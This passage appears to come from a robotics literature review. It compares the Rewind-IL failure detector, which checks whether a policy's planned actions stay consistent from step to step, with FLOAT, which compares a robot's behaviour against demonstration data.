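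Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rewind-IL* that detectors comparing a robot with a fixed set of reference data can mistake harmless changes in the image features for failure. Their own detector checks whether the policy's planned actions suddenly disagree with the plan it made one step earlier. They don't test FLOAT, but their concern plausibly applies to it and to any transport reward computed from images. However, the earlier detector that FLOAT beat by more than 20 points also checks the consistency of planned actions, and adding it to FLOAT made little difference. Zheng and colleagues also note that a failing policy often keeps producing consistent actions while making no progress. A comparison with demonstrations can catch that kind of failure, provided the encoder's output reflects the lack of progress.
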